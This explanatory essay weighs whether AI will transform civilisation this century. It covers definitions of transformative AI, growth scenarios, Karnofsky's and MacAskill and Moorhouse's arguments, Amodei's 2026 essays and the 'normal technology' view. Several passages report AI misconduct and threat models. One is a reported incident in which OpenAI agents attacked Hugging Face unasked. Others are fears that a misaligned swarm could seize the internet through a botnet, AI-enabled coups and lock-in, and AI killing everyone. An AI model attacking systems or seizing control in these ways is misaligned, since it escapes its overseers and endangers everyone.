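# Whether AI will transform human civilisation this century, and how human–AI interaction could define it

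## What it would mean for AI to transform civilisation

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do tasks people use their intelligence for, such as translating a letter or spotting a tumour on a scan. Some researchers expect these systems to change human life this century as deeply as farming and industry once did, and expect later generations to remember the century for the dealings between people and AI systems. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, states that AI will probably bring about a transition this century on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one, unless something interrupts its development.

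At least four claims sit inside that expectation, and any of them could be true while another is false:

- AI systems will become able to do most of the work that people do.
- The effect on society will rival that of a production revolution, which is a change in how humanity produces what it lives on. There have been two, the agricultural and the industrial.
- This will happen before 2100.
- Relations between humans and AI will be the central feature of the change.

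AI systems might become able to do most jobs and still leave society much as it was, if laws, costs or preference kept people in those jobs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that critics may doubt whether even human-level AI would match the industrial revolution by itself. Society could also change enormously while people still did most work other than research. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes systems that lack many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. If the main discovery were a very cheap source of energy, historians might remember the century for the energy and give AI only a brief mention.

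The date is also ambiguous, because a change can become inevitable long before it arrives. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a short note for the grant-making organisation, draws a comparison with 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been close to certain though most of the world had yet to feel them. Open Philanthropy accordingly claimed only a decent chance that developments of the next few decades would more or less lock in AI's impact, making it extremely hard to reverse. Someone who says "before 2100" may mean that people will be living with the change by then, or only that it will be locked in, which is a condition easier to meet but much harder to check.

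### How writers have defined transformative AI

AI with effects of this size is usually called transformative AI. Karnofsky, who was choosing causes for a funder, defined it as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed definition that a technology can meet in any of three ways. AI systems could be able to do everything human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. They could be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over 50 per cent of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver of the transition.

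The "or" between jobs and wages matters because the two tests can give different results. Counting jobs gives a subsistence farmer the same weight as a surgeon, while counting wages gives more weight to rich countries and office work. Software that did nearly all desk work and nothing else might pass the wage test but fail the jobs test. Karnofsky says that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, but that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the conceptual one.

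Dafoe deliberately sets a lower threshold. He defines transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. In a footnote, he says he means intermediate impacts, larger than the routine reorganisation of an industry but smaller than the changes he calls revolutionary, which are on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He concedes that the wider term, while connecting researchers to a broader conversation, may distract them from the impacts that matter most. He defends it on the grounds that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people at the time.

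A year later, *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults, raised the bar again. It described systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution" (quoted in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone). Under this wording, the possibility of such long-term impacts is enough. Karnofsky's conceptual definition requires a system to actually set off a transition, so nobody can apply his label with confidence in advance.

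Other definitions concern ability alone. Zhang and Dafoe asked their respondents about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) goes further and defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Both are versions of the claim about work, and the effect on society has to be argued separately. Knowing that machines can do a fixed list of tasks also doesn't settle whether people will have jobs. In 1800 most people worked the land. Machines have since taken over much of that labour in the richer countries, and people there moved into occupations that no list drawn up in 1800 would have contained.

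Others use "transformative AI" more loosely. In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) apply it to systems that could cause significant and far-reaching changes across civilisation, and they list historical turning points from fire and the wheel to penicillin and the internet. By that standard, transformations are fairly common. Even economists who invoke the industrial revolution may mean something weaker than Karnofsky does. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write of "perhaps the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution", which would be true of any change larger than the one electricity brought, even if it fell short of the Industrial Revolution itself. Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the strict definition misread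 it this way, probably because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" has accustomed them to a much smaller change. From here on, "transformative AI" without a qualifier has Karnofsky's conceptual meaning.

### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution

Because much of the disagreement is about how large the change would be, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could permanently change one domain, such as warfare or education. Their examples are armed drone swarms and AI-driven surveillance, which could alter policing and the power of states. The middle level, transformative AI, could change most important aspects of life, with a broad rise in productivity as one sign. Their candidates are decision-making software that learns from recorded data, and computers that people operate in ordinary language. Radically transformative AI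 could shift the measures people use to track human progress, or reverse trends that had looked permanent. They expect that it would come, if it does, from systems that can do the majority of economically relevant tasks, or from the automation of substantial parts of science. Only this top level corresponds to what Karnofsky calls transformative AI.

All the levels involve practically irreversible change. Under the definition they adopt, a change is irreversible if its effects last, if revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and if it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. They add "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with whatever will, knowledge and resources it has by the time the change has occurred. A technology can cause such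 a change by making lives depend on it. Trying to abolish electricity now would disrupt health care and trade so badly that a catastrophic number of people would very likely die. A technology can also cause such a change by altering incentives, as nuclear weapons did for conflict between great powers.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use this criterion to exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems from their framework, because they think humanity has made much progress against such biases over the past century and so can reverse them to a significant degree. But permanence alone does not make a change transformative. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is now nearly impossible to replace, yet it did not transform civilisation. So they also consider a change's breadth, meaning how many aspects of life it reaches, and its extremity, meaning how large it is for its time.

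Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare and international relations, but their effects, and those of nuclear power, stayed within a few domains. Electricity affected almost everything, but it does not appear to have changed long-run trends in human well-being on its own. The industrial revolution does appear to have changed them, so it ranks a level higher. This ranking is a bit too neat, because breadth and extremity are separate dimensions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone combine them into a single scale because, as they admit, it is practical to stick to cases where the two rise together. A nuclear war would be both broad and extreme. They also concede that AI surveillance, which they place at the lowest level, would have much wider effects than that placement suggests if it led to robust authoritarianism.

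Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that starts with much room for improvement, becomes widely used for many purposes, and prompts inventions elsewhere. Nuclear power has too few uses to qualify. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's view that such technologies drive growth, but that their effect depends on complementary innovation in other sectors. Productivity gains may therefore come long after the original invention.

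A production revolution is an episode in history that may draw on several general-purpose technologies, as the first phases of industrialisation drew on steam power, factories and railways. *Collections* (2022), an essay on why Rome never industrialised, argues that the break came with access to entirely new sources of energy, since agrarian economies could increase output modestly without one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused a change of this size alone. They think AI might be an exception, partly because "AI" names a method behind many technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. Still, calling AI the new industrial revolution is a larger claim than calling it the new electricity, and evidence for the electricity comparison is not yet evidence for that larger claim.

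### A scale for growth

Economic output is the most common measure of transformation, and small differences in its growth rate compound into very large differences in output. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles after ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple from 2026 to 2100 |
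|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | about 1,160 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | about 270 million |

World output has recently grown at roughly the rates in the top two rows. Growth of about 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate, is called explosive growth. The figure in the bottom right corner is a good reason to think that explosive growth would be a burst that could not last until 2100.

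Published scenarios cover much of this range. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes 2.07 per cent a year as the historical trend in economic growth. In its modest scenario, which draws on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth for ten years. If that boost were permanent, output would double in about 32 years instead of 34. In a scenario with much faster growth, the rate climbs to 18 per cent a year and output doubles about every four years.

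The industrial revolution was slow by comparison. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017) charts estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong in which world output per person stays between about 90 and 200 dollars a year (in 1990 prices, adjusted for the cost of living) from ancient times until 1800. Output per person then rises to 300 dollars by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. That is a 33-fold rise in two centuries, or about 1.8 per cent a year. (Total output grew faster, because population grew as well.) At 30 per cent a year, total output would grow 33-fold in a little over thirteen years. A change can thus match the industrial revolution in size without explosive growth if it lasts long enough, but at an ordinary rate of 3 per cent a year, the table shows only a ninefold rise by 2100.

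### What output figures leave out

DeLong is wary of long-run output figures. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he lists six things at play in long-run growth: technologies for manipulating nature, technologies for cooperating in production, necessities and conveniences, luxuries, culture, and technologies of domination. Only the production of necessities and conveniences, with the technologies that support it, seems tractable to him, and even that takes "truly heroic assumptions".

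Muehlhauser puts several measures side by side. Before industrialisation, average life expectancy at birth probably moved between 25 and 30 years, and nearly everyone was extremely poor. By 2000, the world average life expectancy was about 36 years above its highest pre-industrial level. In 1800, fewer than 1 per cent of people lived in a democracy. He also borrows two series from the historian Ian Morris. Energy capture counts the kilocalories that each person uses per day in food, fuel and raw materials. War-making capacity scores a society's military power relative to others across time. It can serve as a proxy for well-being because a society able to bomb the far side of the world within hours can also carry people and medicines there. All of these curves turn sharply upwards shortly after 1800.

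Nothing else in recorded history comes close on these measures, which gives a sense of how demanding the strict definition is. The Second World War killed about 2.9 per cent of the world's people and appears as a small kink in the curve of world population. A universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. The agricultural revolution might compare, but it happened too early to have left this kind of data.

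The curves are less reliable than their shape suggests. Morris covers only the leading regions of West and East, and the pre-industrial part of the life-expectancy curve is a sketch of what historians seem to believe. Muehlhauser says he assumes, but has not shown, that industry caused the upturn. He found no usable long-run series for happiness or the quality of social ties.

These measures also don't show who makes the decisions, which matters a good deal for AI. A country where officials decide and one where they sign whatever an AI system recommends could have the same output, life expectancy and elections. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, includes decision-making power among nine challenges for economists, alongside growth, income distribution, information flows and human well-being. *The economic alignment problem of artificial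 intelligence* quotes an extreme prediction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects growth to stay at 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Whether or not this is likely, output figures would give no warning of it.

### Three kinds of human–AI interaction

Whether relations between humans and AI will be central to the change depends on which relations one means. Human–AI interaction includes both a person talking to a chatbot and a ministry handing decisions to software. It helps to distinguish three kinds of interaction, because findings about one may not apply to the others.

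When a person interacts with an AI system, for example by asking a chatbot about a symptom or confiding in it, the open questions are about trust, dependence and influence. Researchers can study these one user at a time.

An organisation's relationship with its AI systems differs from an individual's. A bank that lets software approve loans has to decide who may overrule it and who is accountable for its mistakes. Each employee may work well with the software while the bank as a whole loses the ability to operate without it.

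Transformation could also mean a society with large numbers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *The Agentic Economy* holds that AI does more than raise productivity, because it can take part in preparing, executing, monitoring and verifying economic action. Once agents with different owners buy, sell and negotiate with one another, they may produce results that none of the owners chose, and a study of any single agent and its user could easily miss them.

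## The view that AI makes this century a turning point

The argument for a change on this scale starts from the fact that designing machines is intellectual work. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

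Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in a 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Neither of them said much about why the process would keep going. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this in *Superintelligence* (2014), treating the speed of improvement as the design effort going into a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. An AI that works on its own design adds to the effort. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, recalcitrance rises too, and the explosion may fizzle out.

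### Karnofsky's "most important century"

An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would not by itself change civilisation. Karnofsky tried to supply the remaining steps in *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series of blog posts. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that Open Philanthropy was already making very large decisions about money on the strength of this hypothesis, though nobody had written the whole argument down in one place. It has roughly five premises:

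1. This century, people will build AI systems that can do everything scientists and engineers do to advance technology.
2. Because such systems are easy to copy and can run fast, research will speed up enormously.
3. This will lead to digital people, misaligned AI (AI with goals that its makers did not intend) or something else that replaces humans as the main force in world events.
4. Whatever is then in charge will create very stable civilisations, which could fill the galaxy and last for billions of years.
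5. People alive today can still influence how the transition goes.

Karnofsky supports the first premise by pointing to the human brain, which is small, made of cheap materials, and able to learn to do science within a lifetime. He sees no reason why a computer could never do the same. This argument shows at most that such a machine is possible. He bases the date on forecasting methods that he calls far from perfect, most of which point to a time well before 2100.

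The second premise depends on being able to copy digital scientists. Training a human scientist takes decades, but a digital one could be copied as many times as there were computers to run the copies. Karnofsky suggests that progress that might otherwise take 100,000 years could then take ten years or even one.

In the third premise, a digital person is a computer simulation so detailed that it does whatever the simulated person would do. Karnofsky thinks such simulations would probably be conscious. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which someone replaces your neurons one at a time with devices that fire in the same way, and you never notice a change. But the premise doesn't require consciousness, because simulations with no inner life could still run companies and armies. Consciousness does affect how much their treatment matters and whether a galaxy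 full of them would be worth having.

Karnofsky says it is very unclear whether all this would be good or bad.

### How MacAskill and Moorhouse get a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a more recent version of the argument that does not depend on digital people or expansion across the galaxy. They focus on Karnofsky's second premise and try to quantify it.

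MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the growth of AI labour. By their estimates, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI workers of the same ability by 25 each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. Multiplying AI's contribution to research by 25 adds little to the total while that contribution is small, but adds an enormous amount once it equals the human contribution. They expect AI to reach this point, which they call parity, within two decades and think it fairly likely within years.

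The next question is how much extra research effort a century of progress in ten years would take. They use a standard equation from growth economics, in which technology improves at a yearly rate

*g* = α × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent on *S* is below one because researchers duplicate one another's work, so ten times as many of them achieve less than ten times as much. Dividing by *A*^2.4 reflects the tendency of people to make the easy discoveries first.

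If research effort grows at 4 per cent a year, the equation implies that total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital, eventually grows at a steady 1.25 per cent a year. Over a century, this multiplies productivity by about 3.5. To achieve the same gain in a decade, productivity must grow ten times as fast. An immediate tenfold jump in the growth rate requires 21.5 times the research effort, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Effort must then rise by 40 per cent a year, or another 29-fold over the decade, to offset the growing difficulty of discovery. In total, research effort must increase about 620-fold.

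| Research effort in the decade after parity | Growth per year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed, by the equation | about 2-fold | about 600-fold |
| Needed, with an allowance for experiments and equipment | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Expected, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Expected, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity, and other progress continues at a slower pace. The aggressive scenario adds a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse see about an even chance that such a loop would accelerate progress. They caution that not every feedback loop lasts. Xerox's 914 photocopier, launched in 1959, let the company's own researchers work a little faster, including on better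 photocopiers, but the effect died out almost at once. A loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance.

Even the conservative scenario exceeds the requirement a thousandfold, so errors in the growth rates hardly matter, though a mistake in the equation could matter a great deal. In a footnote to the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a less favourable model, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. In this model, the AI researchers quickly finish the work that can be done in parallel, then mostly wait for experiments that have to run one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5 per cent a year to just under 20 per cent. This is still more than a tenfold acceleration, but the model omits the growing difficulty of discovery, and they concede that the case no longer seems clear once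 that is included.

They have several replies to the worry about waiting. With so much thinking available, AI systems could design far better experiments and learn more from old data, and simulations could replace some experiments. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so large enough advances in mathematics and computer science could amount to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. I doubt that most people would recognise this as a century of progress, though. The last hundred years brought penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power, and a decade of brilliant mathematics might change ordinary life much less. They think a century's progress or more in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

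### The decisions they think it would force

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about faster change because human beings would not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

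The paper calls a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. Many of these challenges involve decisions that legislatures have barely begun to discuss. Governments would have to settle what rights digital beings have and who may claim resources in space, and to guard against cheap new weapons such as insect-sized drones. By the paper's estimate, a large aircraft hangar could hold one such drone for every person alive.

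Another decision is who commands automated soldiers and police. A dictator today depends on supporters who might refuse an order or change sides. Drones and robots that always obey would remove this check, and a small group that controlled the software could use them to stage a coup.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but they argue against leaving all of them to AI advisers. Some problems will arrive before superintelligence does, and some solutions are available only beforehand. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up holding it. They therefore recommend early steps such as spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries.

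### Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of this view in 2026, is chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. He calls the AI system this would require "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

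Since then, Amodei has written more about AI's dangers. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he set out to map the risks and plan a response. He wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to wield it (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI with nuclear weapons, which reshaped geopolitics, and with the industrial revolution, which reshaped every economic and social question. He expected the country of geniuses to arrive if scaling laws, the observed relation between computing power and AI ability, held for another year or two.

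By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which is the first stage of Good's loop. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. He feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinate among democracies, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

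In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build the technology first. Not everyone who shares his premise agrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an international deal.

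Amodei has a financial interest in people believing that AI is this powerful. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the September essay appeared. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of that sale, while others thought it did not go nearly far enough. Karnofsky also has a stake, since he has taken a job at Anthropic, according to the podcast page for *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*.

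Good and Vinge held this view decades before there was an AI company to promote, and Karnofsky wrote his series while working at a grant-maker, so commercial interest doesn't explain where the view came from. Amodei's commercial interest is still a good reason to want outside evidence for what he reports from within his industry, especially his claim that AI is now accelerating its own development. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Scientific American reported that critics doubted a similar claim by his company.

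### The trouble with long arguments

Each of Karnofsky's five premises may look plausible. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each it would be about 59 per cent, and at 60 per cent each about 8 per cent. People tend to find a story about the future more convincing when it includes vivid detail, even though each detail that has to be true lowers the probability of the whole story.

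This calculation works only if each 80 per cent is the chance of a premise given the ones before it. Someone who thinks AI will automate all of science should probably be more confident about the third premise than someone who has only been told about digital people. If you assess each premise separately at 80 per cent, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, depending on how they are related. The third premise of Karnofsky's argument is also more likely to hold because either digital people or misaligned AI would be enough for it.

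A probability of 33 per cent does not refute the view. Karnofsky's own estimate in the series was a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another, and a funder might reasonably act on a much lower chance. The multiplication does show that the modest versions of the view are considerably more likely to be true. A reader who gives 80 per cent to each step should give 64 per cent to the first two together, and those two come close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse need for their argument.

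Trammell has pointed out a further difficulty with how the argument's supporters see its critics. Imagine that a thousand people read a five-step argument, and that a fifth of those who reach each step reject it and stop reading. About 328 reach the end convinced. They will notice that nearly everyone who finished the argument agrees with them, and that any particular sceptic's objection failed to persuade four out of five people who considered that step. So they will feel very secure, although two thirds of the readers rejected the argument.

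Trammell concludes that widespread disagreement is some evidence against a long argument even when each objection looks weak. I think this is right, but the evidence is limited because people also dismiss arguments when the conclusion sounds strange or when they have no time to consider them. Counting the people who disagree doesn't show how many have good reasons.

### What "most important" means

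Another objection is that there is no way to tell whether the claim is true. Karnofsky offers no measure of a century's importance, so this one can't be compared with, say, the century in which people first planted crops. One sympathetic reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why this isn't the most important century*, grants that the phrase "most important century" is quite vague and proposes a narrower claim, that humanity is passing through a brief and dangerous bottleneck after which it will be much safer. Another sympathetic reader, commenting on *The Most Important Century*, an animated version of the series, asks whether anyone would choose differently if this were only the 17th most important century.

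The vagueness also lets the claim shift from this century to a much longer period. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that even if a galactic civilisation is 100,000 years away, we still live in the most important "pixel" on a timeline of the galaxy. That may be true, but a pixel that wide covers a thousand centuries, so living in it is no reason to single out ours.

His more specific statements hold up better. People could observe whether humans had stopped being the main force in world events, by looking at who commands armies, owns companies and makes discoveries, though they would argue about borderline cases. The prediction of a century's technical progress within a decade of parity is easier still to check, at least in outline. The claim about billions of years is beyond anyone's power to test, and without it the word "most" has little support. (This is quite apart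 from how unlikely it seems in advance that any one century would be the most important of all.)

### Karnofsky's replies on automation and lock-in

Karnofsky has published a list of weak points in his own argument. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* (2021), he considers AI that automates 99 per cent of research and leaves 1 per cent to people. AI systems might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or might run them but have to wait for a regulator. The remaining 1 per cent could become a bottleneck, limiting the whole process because nobody can speed it up. He agrees that this could reduce the effects dramatically, and that he has not shown how AI would avoid it.

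How much a bottleneck matters depends on the share of time it takes. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the project would go ten times faster, which is still enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If the part that AI couldn't speed up took half the original time, the project would go only twice as fast, even with a more capable AI.

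Karnofsky's main reply is that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because together these could form a loop that produces more energy, materials and computing power. This would require less automation, but much of it would be in mines, factories and launch sites, where physical delays are hard to avoid. He admits that his confidence rests partly on his judgement, from conversations, of how well informed each side was, which he calls less reliable than a detailed account of what AI could automate.

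The second weak point is lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), Karnofsky describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. The idea is that advanced technology could remove the causes of social change, such as the ageing and death of rulers, population shifts and natural disasters. Digital people need not age, and a society with enough control over its environment could prevent most of the rest.

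MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a route to lock-in that doesn't require digital people. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it might be able to build AI supporters whose values never change, and use them for surveillance as well as force. Even partial lock-in would count as a grand challenge on their definition, such as a regime permanently seizing 1 per cent of all resources.

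Karnofsky finds competition between societies the hardest source of change to rule out. A single world government with obedient AI systems might keep its founding values for a very long time, but rival powers would each have to adopt whatever helped them survive, whether or not their founders wanted it. The long-run future might then depend on which ways of life compete best, and decisions made this century could matter far less than he supposes.

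## The view that AI is a normal technology

Karnofsky counts bottlenecks among the weak points of his own argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect bottlenecks to determine how fast the whole change happens. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, presents their view as a description, a prediction and a prescription.

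"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI as a tool, and argues that comparing it with a humanlike mind is inaccurate and does little to explain its effects on society. The paper predicts that those effects will unfold over decades, and that people will remain in charge of systems far more advanced than today's. It recommends treating AI as something people can and should control, by means that require neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. A reader can accept the description of current AI and still doubt the prediction, since AI might no longer be just a tool in ten years.

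Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In a 2026 interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI might be transformative "on the scale of electricity, the various industrial revolutions". Mounk replied that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". A change that large could meet Karnofsky's strict definition of transformative AI. The two camps therefore disagree more about how fast the change will come and who will direct it than about how big it will eventually be.

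Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but do not give its probability. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because automated soldiers are central to the coups that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor trace the path from a new method to a changed society and find something that slows each stage. Forecasts of sudden change usually start instead from what AI models can do. The table draws on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*.

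| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Products are less reliable than tests suggest |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn |
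| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The first limit matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI's effects would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. AI researchers did, however, neglect neural networks, the basis of current systems, for decades.

Building products is slower because mistakes outside the laboratory can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because engineers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Office work poses a similar problem because employees never write down much of what they know and companies are reluctant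 to share private data, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each company.

People and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. In other cases the obstacle is political. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

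These stages also feed back into one another. Developers need people to use a product before they can learn what is wrong with it, so slow adoption also slows product development. On this account, the enormous rise in research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate would mainly speed up the invention of methods. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy would still require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, allow such experiments to increase without limit.

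### Predicting sepsis in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors catch it early. Epic, a company that makes hospital software, built a tool to predict it. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alarms. One reason was that the developers had trained it on data showing whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This accidentally revealed part of what the tool was meant to predict, and the information was missing for patients whom nobody had diagnosed yet.

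Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why developers of high-stakes software stick to old methods. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques and a few handpicked variables. Simpler models are easier to check, and regulators often require checks.

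Doctors are similarly cautious. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Malpractice suits, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI.

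The sepsis case only partly supports their argument. It shows that a reliable product is hard to build, but it is poor evidence that hospitals wait for a reliable product before adopting one. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted Epic's tool since 2017. The tool did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices. A flawed product therefore spread fairly widely in a safety-critical field, with no central body monitoring how well it worked.

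Regulation also leaves many gaps. Much administrative software and many tools that advise doctors fall outside the FDA's remit (Stanford Medicine, 2025), and a mental-health chatbot can reach millions of users without proof that it is safe. Clinical trials are slow, and a developer can change the model before the trial ends, so people might already be using a tool while the evidence about it is delayed.

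### Why passing the bar exam says little about practising law

OpenAI's GPT-4 model reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of people taking the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows very little about whether it could do a lawyer's job, which doesn't consist of answering exam questions. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and language models are especially good at recalling and applying what they have memorised.

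Their general point concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Software that sorts legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing involves judgement, and good lawyers may disagree about the best strategy. Automating this work would change the profession far more, but it is much harder to benchmark. Researchers who rely on benchmarks will therefore tend to overestimate AI's practical value.

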